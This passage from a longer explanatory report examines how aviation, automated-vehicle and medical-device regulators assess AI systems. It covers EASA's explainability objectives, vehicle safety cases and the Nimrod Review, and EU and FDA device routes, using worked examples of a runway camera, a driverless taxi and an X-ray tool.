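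Once the company has frozen the trained model and described it layer by layer, it can return to conventional methods and follow DO-178C. The description serves as the requirement for the code, and each loop in the code traces to a layer. The company also has to show that the conversion did not degrade the model, for example if it rounded the weights to fit a smaller chip. An assessor can therefore verify quite thoroughly that the aircraft runs the network the company trained, but has to judge whether that network is good from the data and the statistics.

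EASA seems to recognise that this evidence is weaker than what it is used to. Under Issue 02, it would not at first accept any machine learning component containing items at level A or B, and it would refuse any system that keeps learning in service.

### Which explanations an assessor can check

In ordinary software, structural coverage helps to rule out unintended functions. EASA notes that explanation methods also help to do this for a trained model. If heat maps show that the network is responding to the runway rather than the hangar beside it, engineers have some evidence that it learned the intended function. An unfaithful heat map would weaken the safety argument during development, before any pilot saw it.

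EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results. It separates what engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need from what the pilot or controller needs during operation. Issue 02 contains 19 explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19. The main ones differ considerably in how an assessor could check them.

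| Objective | What the company must do | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-03 | Identify and document its explanation methods | Read the file |
| EXP-04 to 07 | Report confidence, and monitor inputs, outputs and confidence | Run the system inside and outside its domain |
| EXP-09 | Record operational data and provide the means to retrieve them | Reconstruct a known event from the record |
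| EXP-10, 13 and 15 | Decide which outputs need explaining, in what detail and when | Read the file and judge the reasons |
| EXP-14 and 16 | Let users adjust the detail, where the system allows it, and ask for more | Try it |
| EXP-11 and 12 | Make explanations clear, and relevant to judging the output | Watch users work with them |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | EASA proposes no method |

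The objectives on confidence and monitoring are the most testable. If the runway camera reports 90% confidence for each of 1,000 images and has found the runway in about 900 of them, its confidence figure is accurate. To test the input monitor, the assessor can feed the camera images with thicker fog than the domain allows and check whether the monitor flags them. A comparable monitor in the X-ray tool would reject an image of a child if the maker had tested the tool only on adults. These checks are valuable but have little to do with explanation in the everyday sense. Six of the 19 objectives, EXP-04 to EXP-09, concern confidence, monitoring and recording, and a system could meet all six without providing a reason for any particular answer.

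EASA specifies that recorded data must be sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and to identify when cooperation between the system and the crew broke down. Data recorded aboard an aircraft must also survive a crash. With a camera-based system, an investigator could then establish what images the system received and what it output, though not necessarily what in an image led to a given output.

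EXP-03 is easy to check because it only requires the company to identify and document methods that meet the needs it has specified. EASA's examples include saliency maps, which are heat maps like the one in the X-ray tool, and images that most strongly activate a part of the network. EASA calls this material illustrative and expects it to change with research. The objective does not set a fidelity threshold, so a company could presumably satisfy it by choosing a poor method and describing that method carefully.

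The objectives for the end user are more demanding about presentation. EASA suggests that a relevant explanation might state the goal of an action, the sources of the data, or the steps and the weight given to each factor. The amount of detail should suit the user's expertise and the time available, since a pilot in an emergency cannot absorb a long text. Timing matters too. If a system can lower the landing gear by itself, the crew should hear about it beforehand, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. An assessor can examine all of this with a group of pilots and a simulator. (EASA sees no need for special explanations at Level 1A, the lowest class in Issue 02, where the system changes little in the pilot's work. One of its examples is a system that helps the crew to spot other aircraft, so a runway camera that only helps the pilot to see would probably escape most of these objectives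 too.)

Suppose a route adviser recommends diverting to another airport and explains its advice as "weather 60%, fuel 30%, traffic 10%". The explanation is short, clear and on time, it covers the factors a pilot would consider, and pilots in the simulator find it helpful. But the model may have based its advice almost entirely on traffic. Even then, the explanation would do well on clarity, detail and timing and might well pass for relevant, so only EXP-17 would be grounds for rejecting it.

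EXP-17 states that, for each output relevant to the task, "the applicant should ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA lists validity among five attributes meant to make explainability assessable, along with understandability, relevance, level of abstraction and timeliness. It promises to develop all five through its objectives and anticipated means of compliance (the methods it expects to accept as proof), but for validity it provides only the sentence quoted above.

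Several other objectives, including EXP-04 to 06 and EXP-10, also lack an anticipated means of compliance. The omission matters less there, because a competent engineer could design the fog test without help. With EXP-17, it is unclear what the company has to prove. "Valid" could mean that the explanation is faithful, so that weather really did account for 60% of the advice, or that it is correct about the world, so that the weather really was bad. A company could show the second with a weather report, without examining the model. The first reading fits better with EASA's definition of explainability, which concerns how a system produces its results, but the objective does not rule out the second, which is easier to satisfy.

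EASA acknowledges that current technology may fall short of what some of its objectives envisage. It also treats learning assurance as a precondition for explainability, and has separate measures for the risk that remains when nobody can explain a system's inner workings. It seems reasonable to set an objective before anyone has a reliable method for meeting it, but there is a danger that a sentence in a company's file about how it "ensured validity" will be accepted as evidence.

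### The rules still in draft

EASA has since begun to turn this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 for public comment. The draft contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA presents as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. On 3 June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper. According to EASA's announcement (2026), this version adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge). Comments closed on 12 August.

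mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters, picks out two further points. EASA now describes the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability: the company cannot trace an output to a rule, but it can show that the output arose within declared limits. EASA would also let a company lower the required assurance level by one step if the AI makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Issue 02 had allowed no reduction for items inside a machine learning component.

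Neither EASA's announcements of the two drafts nor the paper it prepared for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) mentions a method for showing that an explanation is valid. The paper includes a list of questions to put to companies. One is about how the company has addressed explanations, along with alerts, override and training, but none is about whether an explanation is true to the model.

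EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second notice is supposed to connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a trade-press report, gave 2026 as the notice's date. EASA's September paper lists the first notice among its recent work but does not mention a second, so the second notice had probably not appeared by then. The wider programme runs until 2027, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia.

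The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a more general approach. Its 2024 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance sets out principles and planned work, but no numbered objectives like EASA's. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which the developer freezes before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses, gain experience and rely on industry standards where it can. Applicants get less guidance from the FAA than from EASA, but they also don't have to meet a requirement like EXP-17 without knowing how.

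Both authorities are looking to the same industry standard for the details. A joint group of Europe's EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE is writing it as ED-324/ARP6983. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes it as still under development in September 2025. The standard follows the W-shaped process and reuses as much as possible of DO-178C and the matching standard for hardware. EASA is expected to recognise it as a means of compliance, which would mean that a company following it had met the corresponding rules. A test for the validity of explanations would fit naturally in such a standard.

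Standards for machine learning are less developed in air traffic control. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (January 2026) reported that regulators had published high-level principles, but that no detailed standard existed. Researchers instead built a structured argument for the accuracy of the simulator the paper describes, which is used to train AI agents to direct aircraft.

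### When a tool needs qualification

Another aviation rule, written with compilers and test software in mind, also bears on explanations. Under DO-178C, a company must qualify a tool if the tool replaces or automates a step in the process and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means showing, with evidence suited to the risk, that the company can rely on it for that purpose. A compiler usually needs no qualification, because the company tests the compiled program. A program that checks test results does need it if engineers accept its reports without verifying them.

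EASA's September paper applies the same reasoning to AI tools that approved organisations use. Suppose a maintenance firm uses a model to look for cracks in photographs of engine parts. If an inspector examines every part anyway, the model may not need qualification. If the inspector examines only the parts the model flags, any cracked part the model misses goes back into service, so the firm has to qualify the model to a level that matches the risk.

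The software that draws heat maps is also a tool. If engineers use it to look for problems and confirm whatever they find by other tests, little depends on the software. But if they cite a clean set of heat maps as proof that the network ignores the hangar, they are relying on output that nobody has verified. By the logic of the rule, they should have to qualify the software by showing that its maps change when the network relies on something else. EASA does not spell out this application of the rule, but an assessor could use it to ask what the company concluded from the explanation and who checked that conclusion independently, which is a more concrete question than EXP-17 provides.

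The same question applies to the hospital. A doctor who reads Mrs Smith's X-ray before opening the tool has an independent check on the score. If the doctor looks at the score first and uses the heat map to decide whether to believe it, she is relying on the heat map, so someone would have to verify it too.

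## Road vehicles: the safety case as documented reasoning

Cars, like aircraft, fall under Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so vehicle authorities apply their own rules to the AI in them. For automated driving, those rules increasingly rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer writes the argument, and who checks it depends on the country.

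### Approval before sale, or investigation afterwards

In the EU, a manufacturer cannot sell a new model until a member state's approval authority has approved the type. The authority, or a technical service working for it, examines the documents and tests sample vehicles. In the United States, the manufacturer itself certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before they go on sale, but it tests some of them afterwards, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall.

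The law firm Sidley points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that US federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. A rule that a car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres suits both type approval and self-certification, because everyone who measures the distance should get about the same answer. If the rule is that a car must drive as safely as a careful person, someone has to weigh the evidence. An authority does this under type approval, whereas self-certification leaves it to the company that wants to sell the car. No federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives, although some states require permits.

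### What each standard adds

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian at night. The industry's main standards deal with different reasons why this might happen.

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a loose cable that freezes the camera picture. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent that harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Engineers of a driverless taxi can't lower the level by counting on a driver to prevent the harm.

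The camera may also work as designed and still miss a woman in a dark coat. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of harm, which comes from the limits of the design or from foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for conditions that trigger the problem, such as glare on a wet road, test the system in them, and search for triggers that nobody has thought of. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on the type approval of fully automated vehicles, makes the same division, using "functional safety" for hazards from malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards without a fault, including missed detections.

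ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals with the AI element itself. It adapts the two older standards to machine learning, with guidance on data, training, testing and monitoring in use, much like EASA's learning assurance. It would be relevant, for example, if the network missed the woman because few of its training images showed people in dark clothes.

UL 4600 (2020) is about the safety case as a whole. ISO 26262 already requires a safety case, as MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes, but only for functional safety. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, UL 4600 extends the argument to the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes. UL 4600 lists topics that the company must address and calls for an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving and no minimum number of test miles.

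### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two texts with a shared technical basis. According to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, UN Regulation No. 185 is for places that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to write it into national law.

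Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. China published its own mandatory standard on the same day as the notice, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

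The EU's 2022 regulation covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas and on fixed routes, as well as automated parking. Approvals under it were limited to small series, which according to Europalov means at most 1,500 registrations per type a year. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the Commission lifted that limit in March 2026, but only for parking systems.

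The UN texts make four main demands on the manufacturer:

- It must run a safety management system, the procedures by which it controls safety from development to retirement, and have it audited.
- It must submit a safety case, which the authority reviews.
- It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. The authority may demand further tests.
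- It must monitor vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them.

Vehicles must also carry a data recorder. Sidley found no quantitative performance thresholds in the draft, which instead contains requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair explained that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

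The UN's general benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver", whereas the EU's 2022 regulation compares the risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in similar service. The two could differ considerably because real drivers include drunk and tired ones, so a system could be safer than the average driver without matching a careful one. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would ask manufacturers to explain how they apply the UN benchmark, without presuming any one approach to be better. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

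The rules for assessors also have gaps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision on how to assess them. EASA's objective on valid explanations has a similar gap.

### One branch of a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions. A claim is a statement that could be false. Evidence is something an auditor can inspect, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim, and an assumption is anything the argument relies on without evidence.

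Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless taxi that will operate in one city at up to 50 km/h. Its top claim is that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk there. The company breaks this into smaller claims about perception, planning, braking and so on, including one that the perception system detects pedestrians at night well enough.

The company has to turn "well enough" into numbers. At 50 km/h the taxi covers 13.9 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react, it travels about 7 metres before it starts to brake. On a wet road the company assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s², so stopping takes another 13.9² / (2 × 4), or about 24 metres. The company adds a margin to the total of 31 metres and requires detection at 35 metres or more, with at most one late detection in 1,000 encounters.

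As evidence, the company records 3,000 separate night-time encounters not used in training, and the system detects every pedestrian in time. If the true rate of late detections were one in 1,000, the probability of seeing none in 3,000 encounters would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below its limit, if the encounters are a fair sample.

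| Part | What the company writes | What an auditor can confirm | What remains judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | At night, the system detects pedestrians at 35 m or more in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters | The requirement is on file and applies to this version | Whether one late detection in 1,000 is acceptable |
| Argument | The taxi stops within 31 m, so detection at 35 m leaves time to stop | The arithmetic and the measured reaction time | Whether the argument omits important cases, such as a child who steps out from behind a van 10 m ahead |
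| Assumption | The brakes achieve 4 m/s² on wet roads | Brake tests on a wet track | Whether the track is as slippery as the city's worst streets |
| Evidence | 3,000 encounters with no late detection | The recordings exist, the labels are right, and a rerun gives the same result | Whether the people and streets recorded are typical of the city |

The judgements in the last column can matter more than the checks. Suppose only 60 of the 3,000 encounters involve someone in a wheelchair. If the system detected 5% of wheelchair users too late, which is fifty times the limit, it would still have about a 5% chance of detecting all 60 in time. An auditor can count the encounters with wheelchair users, but no standard lists every group the company should have counted separately. The limit is also debatable. If the company's fleet has 20,000 such encounters a night, a limit of one in 1,000 allows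 20 late detections every night. Most would probably not end in a collision, but the company needs another branch of the argument to show why.

A claim in a safety case can also be true without showing that the vehicle is safe. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, so a claim that it detected people early enough would have been true that night. But the system never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing its classification and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict her path.

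Some assumptions depend on people outside the manufacturer. For instance, the fleet operator has to keep the taxi's cameras clean. In a proposal for low-speed automated vehicles, the vehicle engineering firm HORIBA MIRA (2023) therefore expects one safety case report from the manufacturer on the system and another from the operator on its deployment.

The evidence also applies to only one version of the network. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working text treats a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing the manufacturer's procedures for managing AI instead, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. This would save a lot of work, but the assessor's only evidence for each update would be about those procedures.

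### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with a Ministry of Defence team. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot air duct.

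The review found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The ministry's team then rated the fire risk from the duct as tolerable. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. This belief had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not stop it.

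Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the safety case format itself encourages people to look for evidence that a system is safe, and that they may overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be dangerous.

Advocates of safety cases reply that the Nimrod shows what happens when people do the work badly. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have since proposed Assurance 2.0, which requires authors to record the doubts that could defeat their argument and then resolve them. In the taxi's safety case, the shortage of wheelchair users would be such a doubt. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026) proposes that reviewers assess each claim separately, including whether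 the company has a defined process behind the claim and has applied that process.

The reply defends good safety cases convincingly, and a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. It is less reassuring about the cases that regulators will receive. A taxi company whose cars have driven millions of miles may also come to believe that they are safe anyway. Templates are useful, but they add to the risk. Wagner and Carlan (2024) describe a framework with a ready-made argument structure to help companies write and manage their safety cases, but a hurried team could fill in the structure without thinking much about its own vehicle. Proposed UN guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would require each case to be tailored to its system and assessed on its own merits.

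The danger is greatest where nobody outside the company reviews the safety case. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system was safe enough. NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving and may include a chapter on safety cases, but the guidance is voluntary.

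### The developers' reasoning and the system's reasoning

A safety case documents the developers' reasoning and, like technical documentation, covers the system in general rather than single decisions. Explaining why a driverless taxi braked for one pedestrian but not for another would require an account of the system's own reasoning.

A safety case and an explanation of a single output can each be good without the other. The maker of the X-ray tool could argue from a clinical trial that doctors miss fewer pneumonias when they use it, and the argument would hold even if the heat map were unfaithful. An assessor would learn very little about the next thousand braking decisions from a perfectly faithful explanation of one.

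The vehicle regimes require an account from the developers. Manufacturers applying under the EU's 2022 regulation must submit an outline of the software architecture, the safety concept and the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined", all written by engineers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the main parts of the UN draft, and none of them requires an explanation of individual driving decisions. The manufacturer must investigate serious events, but people write those accounts too.

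A pending proposal from Canada, three European countries and a road safety group comes slightly closer. If a system broke off handing control to the user, it would have to tell the user why, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The reason might be that the user did not take the wheel in time. Engineers can program this message in advance, and an assessor can test it easily because the rule that triggers it is known. The message would not explain why a neural network failed to detect a person.

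Balcombe (2023) presented a harder case, the "Molly Problem", to a symposium of the International Telecommunication Union. An empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly with no witnesses, and the problem is how the driving software can explain what happened. In Tempe, investigators could work out much of what happened because Uber's software worked in stages and logged labels such as "vehicle" and "bicycle". Those labels were part of the computation that controlled the car, not a post-hoc explanation.

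Newer "end-to-end" systems use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera images to driving decisions, and may produce no such labels. In October 2026, Japan raised this with the UN working group, saying it is hard to see how these models decide, reproduce their behaviour and find the cause of an accident. It proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. Meanwhile, a manufacturer could train its model to describe its reasons in words, but the description may not reflect how the model actually decided.

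## Medical devices: intended use, clinical evidence and planned changes

Vehicle authorities accept an argument built on test drives and brake measurements, but medical device authorities also expect clinical evidence of how a product performs on patients. They judge that evidence against the manufacturer's stated use. The X-ray tool counts as a medical device in both the EU and the United States. Under an unusual rule in US law, a good enough explanation can exempt some other medical software from review.

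### Why the intended use matters so much

EU law calls the stated use the "intended purpose", and takes it from the manufacturer's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. US law speaks of "intended use" and also takes account of what the company says in its marketing. The same software can need quite different evidence depending on one sentence:

| What the maker says the tool is for | Likely EU class | Likely US route |
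|---|---|---|
| Helping radiologists decide which adult chest X-rays to read first | IIa | 510(k), as triage software |
| Helping doctors to detect and diagnose pneumonia in adults | IIa or IIb | 510(k) if a similar device is on the market, otherwise De Novo |
| Diagnosing pneumonia in adults without a doctor | IIb or III | De Novo or premarket approval |

Under Rule 11 of the EU Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa at least. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule would put most diagnostic software in class III, because almost any missed disease can kill, so a product's class depends heavily on how the rule is interpreted. In June 2025, European authorities revised their guidance on classifying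 software (Sobande, 2025).

In the United States, the stated use also determines whether the tool may have a heat map. Under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) definition, radiological triage software does not mark or highlight a location in the original image. If the maker wants to show doctors where the pneumonia is, the tool belongs in another category, for which the FDA expects evidence that doctors read X-rays better with the tool.

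A hospital's use of a device can change after the sale. Suppose the certificate covers adults whose X-rays a doctor also reads, but the hospital starts using the tool on children, and the night staff start treating patients on the score alone. The certificate remains valid and the software is unchanged, but the evidence no longer covers how the tool is used. Its 92% detection rate for pneumonia was measured in adults, and the maker assumed in its risk analysis that a doctor would catch some of the errors. The hospital's policy of treating at once when the score exceeds 0.8 may already go beyond the intended use.

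US doctors may generally use a device in ways its label does not cover, but the company is not allowed to promote those uses. Under the MDR, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties. However, it is not obvious that night-shift staff make such a change when they habitually use a device outside its intended purpose.

### The European route

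The maker of the X-ray tool would normally follow two international standards. One, IEC 62304, covers the software's life cycle, including planning, requirements, design, testing, release, maintenance and the handling of reported problems. It has three safety classes, from A (no injury possible) to C (death or serious injury possible), and requires more detailed records for the higher classes. A missed pneumonia can kill, which points to class C. But the standard lets a maker take account of protective measures outside the software, including healthcare procedures. The maker might therefore argue for a lower class because a doctor reads every X-ray, but that argument would fail on the night shift described above.

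IEC 62304, which dates from 2006, covers the code around a neural network but not what the network has learned. DO-178C has the same limitation in aviation.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard, requires the maker to list hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduce the risks and judge whether what remains is acceptable. The maker should first try to make the design itself safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. It must also verify that each measure works. If the maker's risk file lists the heat map as a protection against doctors accepting wrong scores, the assessor can therefore ask for evidence that doctors reject more wrong scores when they see the heat map. If the maker describes the heat map only as a convenience, the assessor no longer has this basis for asking.

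The clinical evaluation of software requires the maker to show that the output is linked to the disease, that the software produces it accurately and reliably, and that the results are clinically meaningful in the intended patients. For the X-ray tool, the maker would present published evidence that cloudy areas in the lung indicate pneumonia, tests of the software on labelled images, and a study of how many cases of pneumonia it finds in adults like those in the hospitals that will buy it. All three requirements concern the score, and the evaluation covers the heat map only if the maker makes a claim about it.

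A notified body then audits the maker's quality system and reviews technical documentation. MedTech Dive reported that member states had designated 51 notified bodies for medical devices by October 2025. For classes IIa and IIb, the notified body reads the files for only a sample of the maker's devices. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of member-state representatives, confirmed in non-binding answers (MDCG (2025)) that sampling continues when the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements. For class IIa, the body must assess at least one device in each category before it issues a certificate. If the maker sells ten imaging tools in one category, the body could certify them all after reading the file on a tool for wrist fractures, and might not read the X-ray tool's file until a later surveillance visit. MDCG gave its answer on sampling before the July 2026 amendment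 to the AI Act and may revise it.

MDCG described transparency and explainability as "binding obligations" for high-risk devices, which the maker must address in its risk and quality management and the conformity assessment must verify. It also read the AI Act as adding a duty to validate a device's transparency and human oversight, alongside its accuracy. That goes further than the wording of Articles 13 and 14, but MDCG did not name a test. It asked for interpretation tools that make outputs "meaningful and trustworthy", but a doctor could easily find an unfaithful heat map both meaningful and trustworthy.

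A hospital that builds the tool itself can avoid assessment by a notified body. MDCG explained that devices made and used only within a health institution need no third-party assessment if they meet the MDR's conditions, so they are not high-risk under the AI Act. It acknowledged the risks and promised further guidance. This gap seems more important than the one for custom-made devices, because hospitals have plenty of X-rays and many employ data scientists.

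The AI Act's role could still shrink. The July 2026 amendment left medical devices in Section A of Annex I, but a pending revision of the MDR, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, would move them to Section B. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, recorded that several member states supported limiting the Act's application to devices, while some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. The German Medical Association (2026) wants lawmakers either to drop the move or to write the high-risk requirements into the MDR, along with Article 26's duties for deployers. If devices moved to Section B without those additions to the MDR, the Act's duty to make the X-ray tool's output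 interpretable would disappear, leaving the MDR's more general rules on information for users.

### The American routes

The FDA reviews devices itself instead of delegating to notified bodies. The most common route for AI devices is the 510(k), in which the company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kinds of safety questions and that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

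If no predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request. The FDA then creates a new category with its own controls, and later products can use the device as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

A 510(k) is quicker, but it shows only how a product compares with an older one, called the predicate. If nobody tested the predicate's heat map, the maker of the X-ray tool can match it with another untested heat map. The FDA can ask for more evidence, and for some categories its controls require a reader study, in which doctors read the same images with and without the software.

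According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device on 7 January 2026. That guidance was based on an international document with much the same three parts as the European evaluation.

### When an explanation decides whether anyone reviews the product

In December 2016, Congress removed some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet all four criteria:

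1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions, or makes recommendations to them, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
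4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The X-ray tool fails the first criterion, and its maker cannot change that by adding to the explanation. The guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribes in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), gives the example of software that highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses their severity, which the FDA classes as a device. Congress drew the line by type of input, not by whether doctors can check what the software finds. A radiologist can look at the X-ray herself, which is a better independent check than many text-based tools allow. The FDA notes that it has regulated image analysis for many years.

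Other software for the same patient could be exempt. One of the FDA's examples is a program that uses clinical guidelines to list tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms, which is exempt if it also meets the fourth criterion. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against another program, which turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with one recommended diagnosis. The rules would apply in full if the program analysed the image to produce those findings.

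The FDA introduced the leniency towards a single recommendation in its revision of 6 January 2026, which it reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. Software that gives one specific answer still fails the third criterion, so it is still legally a device. But if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules. An official confirmed at a town hall in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that this can cover a program that returns a single risk score. The revision also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours fails the fourth criterion because the doctor has too little time to consider the reasons for the prediction.

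To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker state the intended use and patients, identify the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also give relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. In one FDA example, a program reads a woman's medical record and latest mammogram report and suggests options for follow-up. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and its use is not urgent. The program is still a device because doctors cannot see which inputs it considers, whether its developers kept the training and validation data separate, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

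The maker could respond by disclosing the inputs, describing the data and adding a list of the three most influential variables, perhaps from a feature attribution method. The program might then be exempt. But if the list were unfaithful, it would have helped the program avoid the review that might have revealed the problem. According to the guidance, makers may need usability tests to find out whether they meet the criterion. When asked at the town hall what such tests should show, the official said that the FDA had no specific recommendations, but might ask for test results if it doubted that a product was exempt. He also said that software based on a large language model could qualify if it sufficiently enabled doctors to review the basis for its recommendations.

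This is less worrying for some programs than for others. If a program recommends an antibiotic and cites a guideline for the patient's age and symptoms, the doctor can check the guideline. If the guideline does prescribe it, the recommendation is sound even if the program reached it in some other way. But if the program found a statistical pattern in 100,000 records, the doctor has no guideline to check and must rely mostly on the list of variables. It would be sensible for the FDA to require evidence of faithfulness for programs of that kind, but not for those that merely apply guidelines.

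European law has no matching exemption. Under Rule 11, software that informs a diagnosis is in class IIa or higher, however well it explains its output.

### Retraining the X-ray tool under a change plan

A manufacturer that improves its model every few months would normally have to consider each time whether the update needs a new review. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommended that the plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the new data, the retraining, the performance tests and their pass marks, and how the update reaches users. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can release the update without a new submission. It cannot use the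 plan to change what the device is for.

Suppose version 3.1 of the X-ray tool misses too many pneumonias in images from portable machines. The maker's plan allows it to retrain the same network on more of these images, for adults only. The maker must then test the retrained network on 2,000 new X-rays, of which 1,000 show pneumonia (200 from portable machines) and 1,000 do not (100 from portable machines).

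| Measure | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 | Limit in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonias found, all machines | 920 of 1,000 (92.0%) | 931 of 1,000 (93.1%) | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 90% |
| Pneumonias found, portable machines | 160 of 200 (80.0%) | 180 of 200 (90.0%) | Better than version 3.1 |
| Pneumonias found, fixed machines | 760 of 800 (95.0%) | 751 of 800 (93.9%) | A fall of at most 2 percentage points |
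| False alarms, all machines | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 111 of 1,000 (11.1%) | At most 12% |

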